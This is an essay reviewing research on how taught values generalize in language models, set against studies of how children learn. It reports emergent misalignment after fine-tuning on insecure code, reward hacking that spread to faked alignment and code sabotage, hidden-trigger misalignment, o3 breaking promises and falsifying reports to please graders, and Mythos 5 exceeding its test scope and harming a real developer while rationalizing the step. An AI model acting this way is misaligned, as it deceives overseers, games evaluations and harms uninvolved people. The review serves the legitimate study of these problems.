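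Carruthers suggests combining the two sides: people have built-in mechanisms for learning values, which let a child quickly pick up whatever her culture cares about. If so, it makes little sense to ask how much of honesty is inborn and how much is taught. A child in one society may learn that lying to a guest is shameful, and a child in another that it's polite, but both learn through the same readiness to feel ashamed in front of people who matter to them.

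The evidence about rules makes it reasonable to assume that a learner can acquire fairly subtle moral knowledge from examples. That supports the hope that models will understand what people mean by honesty or harm. It gives much less support to the idea that rewarding a model for honest answers will work as praise does for a child, because the child already wanted something from the person praising her. A developer who wants rewards to work the same way would need to find out whether pretraining has given the model anything that plays a similar role to that desire, and what happens to it once the rewards begin.

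## How taught values spread in language models

Researchers can fine-tune a language model on one narrow kind of behavior and then test it on something unrelated. Nobody would run a similar experiment on a child by deliberately teaching her a bad habit to see what else about her changed. These fine-tuning experiments bear more directly on the comparison with children than the ones on syllables or grammar, because they measure what a model does after training as well as what it knows.

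### Insecure code and a harmless reason for it

In early 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned models then sometimes praised Nazis, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

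Most answers were still normal. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) notes that the misbehavior appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions Betley's team selected, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions the team registered in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how far the lesson spread.

Two control groups help to explain the effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code written for the same requests stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the problem. Models fine-tuned on the insecure code also stayed well behaved when the users in their examples asked for it and gave a harmless reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models learned to write the same flawed code, but in a setting where an honest assistant would have written it too.

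*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeats the comparison between secure and insecure code with four models. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behavior.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
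| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code made every model behave much worse. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, by about a third as much for Qwen3, so some of their decline probably came from fine-tuning itself.

People don't seem to learn like this. A programmer who gets used to writing careless code may become careless about other work, but the habit doesn't lead him to praise Nazis. So the result counts against the view that children are good evidence about models, at least if that means a lesson will spread about as far in a model as in a child. It also doesn't fit Sutskever's version of the opposing view, because this lesson spread far too widely, whereas he worried that models would apply their lessons too narrowly.

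### Cheating with permission

Betley's models imitated examples that somebody had chosen. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a more realistic case, in which a model learned bad behavior during reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code.

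*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes the company's attempts to repair the damage. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. Training it on documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad removed the wider misbehavior. A simpler method, which researchers call inoculation prompting, also worked well. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but showed much less of the other bad behavior.

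The model still cheated and was rewarded for it when it had permission, so the reward alone can't explain the sabotage. What spread depended on what cheating meant in that setting, which the model had learned mostly from human text. This supports Millidge's idea that children and models both attach good or bad feelings to a concept, and that those feelings then spread to related concepts. The result also somewhat resembles what happened with toddlers, for whom helping seemed to change its meaning when they got a reward for it. The study is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that pretraining will matter less and less as reinforcement learning takes over, though he was thinking of far longer training.

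### Lessons that stay in their setting

Giving a harmless reason for bad behavior in training data may only confine the resulting misalignment to certain settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the models that had learned to write insecure code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 still behaved well on the usual questions. But when the researchers added a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost none with either wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

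The researchers also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. After training in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip.

Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar result. In one experiment, GPT-4o trained on a mix of 90% insecure code examples and 10% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% of them when told to format its answers like code. Further training on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, reducing the rate with the code format to 0.41% in models that had first learned from insecure code alone.

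Inoculation prompting had odder side effects when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious assistant, which should have made the bad code unsurprising. Without any such instruction, the fine-tuned model mostly behaved well. But telling it to be truthful or truth-seeking could lead to misaligned answers, which the same words did not do with the original model. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to behave badly when a conversation began by describing what kind of assistant it was.

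These results fit shard theory better than any others on fine-tuning. Pope and Turner expect values to be strongest in the circumstances where they formed, and these models behaved roughly that way. The nine-month-olds who heard only words containing "di" may have done something similar, since what they learned seemed to apply only to other words with "di". But a person can usually tell which circumstances matter. A child might learn to behave differently when her parents are out, but she wouldn't become cruel whenever somebody mentioned fish. So what models and children learn can be tied to particular settings, but the settings differ. That difference matters more for safety than the similarity, because a developer who tested the recipe model only on ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

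### Choosing among characters

The most popular explanation of these results starts with pretraining. To predict how a story continues, a model has to track what each character wants and how that sort of person tends to act. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model thereby learns to simulate an enormous range of characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, when someone talks to Claude, the model predicts what the Assistant would say next. The three authors work at Anthropic and say the basic idea isn't new.

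The account also predicts how a lesson will spread. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and training shifts the model toward characters who would have given that answer. In its simplest form, this follows the rule for updating odds:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to put a flaw in a user's code. One example of such code raises the odds to 1 to 50, and three raise them to 8 to 1. But if the user asked for flawed code, a helpful character would be just as likely to write it, so the odds don't change. This is why, on the persona account, a harmless reason for the flaw makes such a difference.

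Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning probably does more than update the odds. They also compare it to teaching a child, who learns to be a bully if she is praised for bullying, but learns to act if she is praised for playing a bully in the school play. The comparison illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that children and models learn in the same way.

The persona account suggests that a model that misbehaves after learning from insecure code is more like a reader judging a stranger than like someone whose own character is changing. A reader who learns that a character in a novel secretly sabotages his customers' software will suspect him of other crimes, because she knows almost nothing else about him. A real person who started sabotaging software would still have a family, friends and a past, and his other habits wouldn't change overnight.

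If the account is right, a model can end up with recognizably human traits without acquiring them as a human does. That supports Carlsmith's argument that a model's motives are likely to be made of human concepts because it learns those concepts early. It counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect strange drives, since these models behaved like familiar villains. A short statement on Anthropic's *persona selection model* goes further: "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like." That claim covers how today's assistants talk and behave, but much heavier training could produce something different.

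### Evidence from inside the models

Several teams have looked for these characters in models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-4o by Wang and others, who found a pattern of activity that grew stronger in models that had become broadly misaligned. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. A version of it already exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

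Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided. Patterns a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than those it developed during later training, so researchers may find the humanlike patterns first and miss the rest.

The most direct test comes from Nadaf's July 2026 paper. He had a 14-billion-parameter model, already trained as an assistant, process the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Any difference in the model's activity therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. In four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, the differences lay in much the same few directions. Their average overlap was 0.51, where 1 means identical and chance would give about 0.0008.

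Nadaf then blocked these directions while fine-tuning the model on harmful material. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. When he strengthened the directions in the original model, which had no harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. He also found that the same amount of bad data did more damage when it covered four subjects rather than one, much as infants generalize more broadly from varied examples.

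This is strong evidence that the misbehavior in this model depends on its representation of who is speaking. It is less clear that blocking the directions stopped the narrow bad behavior from spreading, because the model no longer learned that behavior at all. Nadaf also can't tell whether the directions came from pretraining, because he started with a model already trained as an assistant. The persona account best explains why an educational reason for writing insecure code would reduce misalignment, but that effect didn't appear in the model's answers. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational reason.

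### Doubts about the persona account

Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning partly breaks a model's ability to tell characters apart, in addition to shifting which one it plays. They had models answer 30 questions about morality in the role of 100 different people, ten times each, because a model that had only switched characters should still be able to play the others. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers in the same role also varied more between attempts.

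The damage probably isn't general, because the models did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge. The harmful content of the insecure code explains only part of it, since training on secure code also caused a good deal of damage. Secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%. Across the four models, it reduced a measure of consistency by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code.

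Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. Erosion alone wouldn't explain why Betley's models stayed well behaved when the same code came with a harmless reason, though it might play a larger part in models like Nadaf's. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether the character fully explains what the model does.

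Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the model a task it tends to prefer, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. When the model had to continue the user's sentence about how the coin had landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many versions of this test, the pretrained model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. If a model merely predicted what each character would say, the Assistant's preferences should not affect its prediction of the user's coin flip.

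The persona account is probably most accurate when later training adds little to what pretraining taught. In an online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader asked how anyone would notice if goals that belonged to no character emerged as reinforcement learning grew. Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the account predicted behavior no worse during 2025, when companies greatly increased such training.

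### When people draw conclusions from their own acts

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people, too, partly learn what they are like by noticing what they do. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked homeowners in California to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yards, and 17% agreed. In another group, who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed to the large one. Nearly half agreed if they had first been asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had done the small favor came to see themselves as the sort who support good causes. Later experiments found much smaller effects on average.

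Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tried something similar with children in 1980. After children of about eight had shared, an adult told some that they must be the kind of person who likes to help, and told others only that sharing had been a good thing to do. The children who heard about their character were later more generous in different situations. Five-year-olds didn't show this difference.

Neither experiment is close enough to Betley's for a real comparison. People did one harmless favor, and the researchers then looked for more kindness or public spirit. A matching experiment would have people harm strangers in small ways thousands of times, give half of them a good reason, and then check whether the rest had become cruel about unrelated things. The human studies do support the more modest idea that an act affects later behavior partly through what people think it shows about them. That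 lends some support to the comparison with children, though perhaps not with very young ones.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to do whatever its grader rewards, regardless of character. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 was much more willing than an early one to let the grader's wishes decide whether it kept a promise. The early version's beliefs about the grader roughly doubled the odds, p / (1 − p), that it would break its promise, while the late version's beliefs multiplied those odds by nearly 70.

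The late version showed the same pattern in a second test, where it had a reason to falsify a report. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please graders, users or developers. The method usually identified which group a model had been trained to please, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

Models that learn to cheat seem to become more responsive to graders' preferences in general. Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's coding style followed what it believed the grader preferred. In one open model from OpenAI, learning to cheat on programming tests raised the average effect from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents about graders never mentioned the specific cheats these models had learned, so the models had probably learned something broader than those cheats.

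These results favor Byrnes most, since he expected heavy training on reward to teach a model to avoid getting caught, and the late version of o3 did something close to that. They count against Turner's claim that learners don't usually come to pursue reward itself. The persona account can accommodate them, because human text describes many people who will do whatever earns a good evaluation. But it can explain both a model that keeps its promises and one that keeps them only when the grader rewards it, so it doesn't help much in predicting which one training will produce.

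The evidence about o3 comes mostly from short, simple tasks. The method may also stop working as models get better at recognizing tests. In one example, a model chose to do what users wanted because it predicted that graders would reward it for putting users first. If this reasoning became common, a model aiming only for a high grade could look like one aiming to benefit people.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

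In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the computer-security skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model, which had internet access, took harmful, unauthorized action against a software developer who had no part in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organizations. The institute says no real harm resulted.

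In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had simply failed to realize that the developer was real. They took its notes from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that he was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

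With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and wasn't part of its task. But when it carried on with the task, it went ahead as often as before. With all 16 additions, it went ahead in every observed run. Even when its notes included an added section telling it not to, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared often did things that the models themselves had said would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

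Mythos 5 often justified its actions by writing that the developer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that the evidence clearly didn't support, and all of them favored the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. Their tentative explanation is that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

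That would be the kind of uneven generalization Sutskever described. The result also fits Byrnes's view that a model can know what people disapprove of without having a motive to avoid it. It raises a concern about Carlsmith's proposal, which depends on models reliably refusing certain acts. This model didn't always refuse, even when its notes included an instruction to do so. A clear instruction from the user might have worked better.

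But people also fail to act on what they believe. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, but this made no reliable difference to whether they helped. So a gap between judgment and conduct doesn't by itself show that a model's values work differently from a person's. Hurrying past a stranger is morally very different from harming one, though, and the students hadn't just been asked whether the man needed help.

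Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to measure how common such behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to carry out the harmful act in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, but this is poor evidence of good values, because the reason was mostly that it ran into practical obstacles or expected to.

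Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 and usually gave the right reason for stopping. But they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their values, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs, and this suspicion may have improved their behavior. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its surroundings were fake, and it might have behaved better if it had thought they were real. So these scenarios can't show how GPT-6 Astra or the newer Anthropic models would treat real people.

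### Teaching the reasons

If a girl's mother forbids her to read her sister's diary and explains that people need privacy, the girl can also work out what to do about messages and overheard phone calls. Anthropic hopes for something similar with the constitution it published in January 2026. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, while an earlier version listed separate principles.

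On the persona account, a constitution can also describe a character that hardly appears in the pretraining text. Fiction has many murderous computers but few AI systems that are honest, useful and comfortable with being switched off. Marks and colleagues say the constitution is partly meant to supply such a character, which training can then bring out.

Descriptions can change what a model does. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they later told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. These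 results favor Millidge's view that values can begin as concepts learned from language, though describing good behavior is different from giving reasons for it.

Some models are trained to reason from written principles. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught o3 to recall and apply principles against deceiving people before it acted. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which could account for some of the improvement. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made wrong answers expected. The models misbehaved less in other conversations if their training examples included the reasoning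 behind each answer, though the misbehavior didn't disappear.

Evidence about children has a similar weakness. Parents who explain how an act has hurt someone tend to have more considerate children, but this may be partly because considerate children are easier to reason with.

None of these studies isolates the effect of giving reasons. To isolate it, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same good examples, but include the reasons for only one copy. They would then test both on cases that the examples didn't cover but the reasons did. The test would have to have both copies do a long, difficult task where doing the right thing meant failing to finish. Direct questions wouldn't be enough, since Mythos 5 could explain why an act was wrong and then do it.
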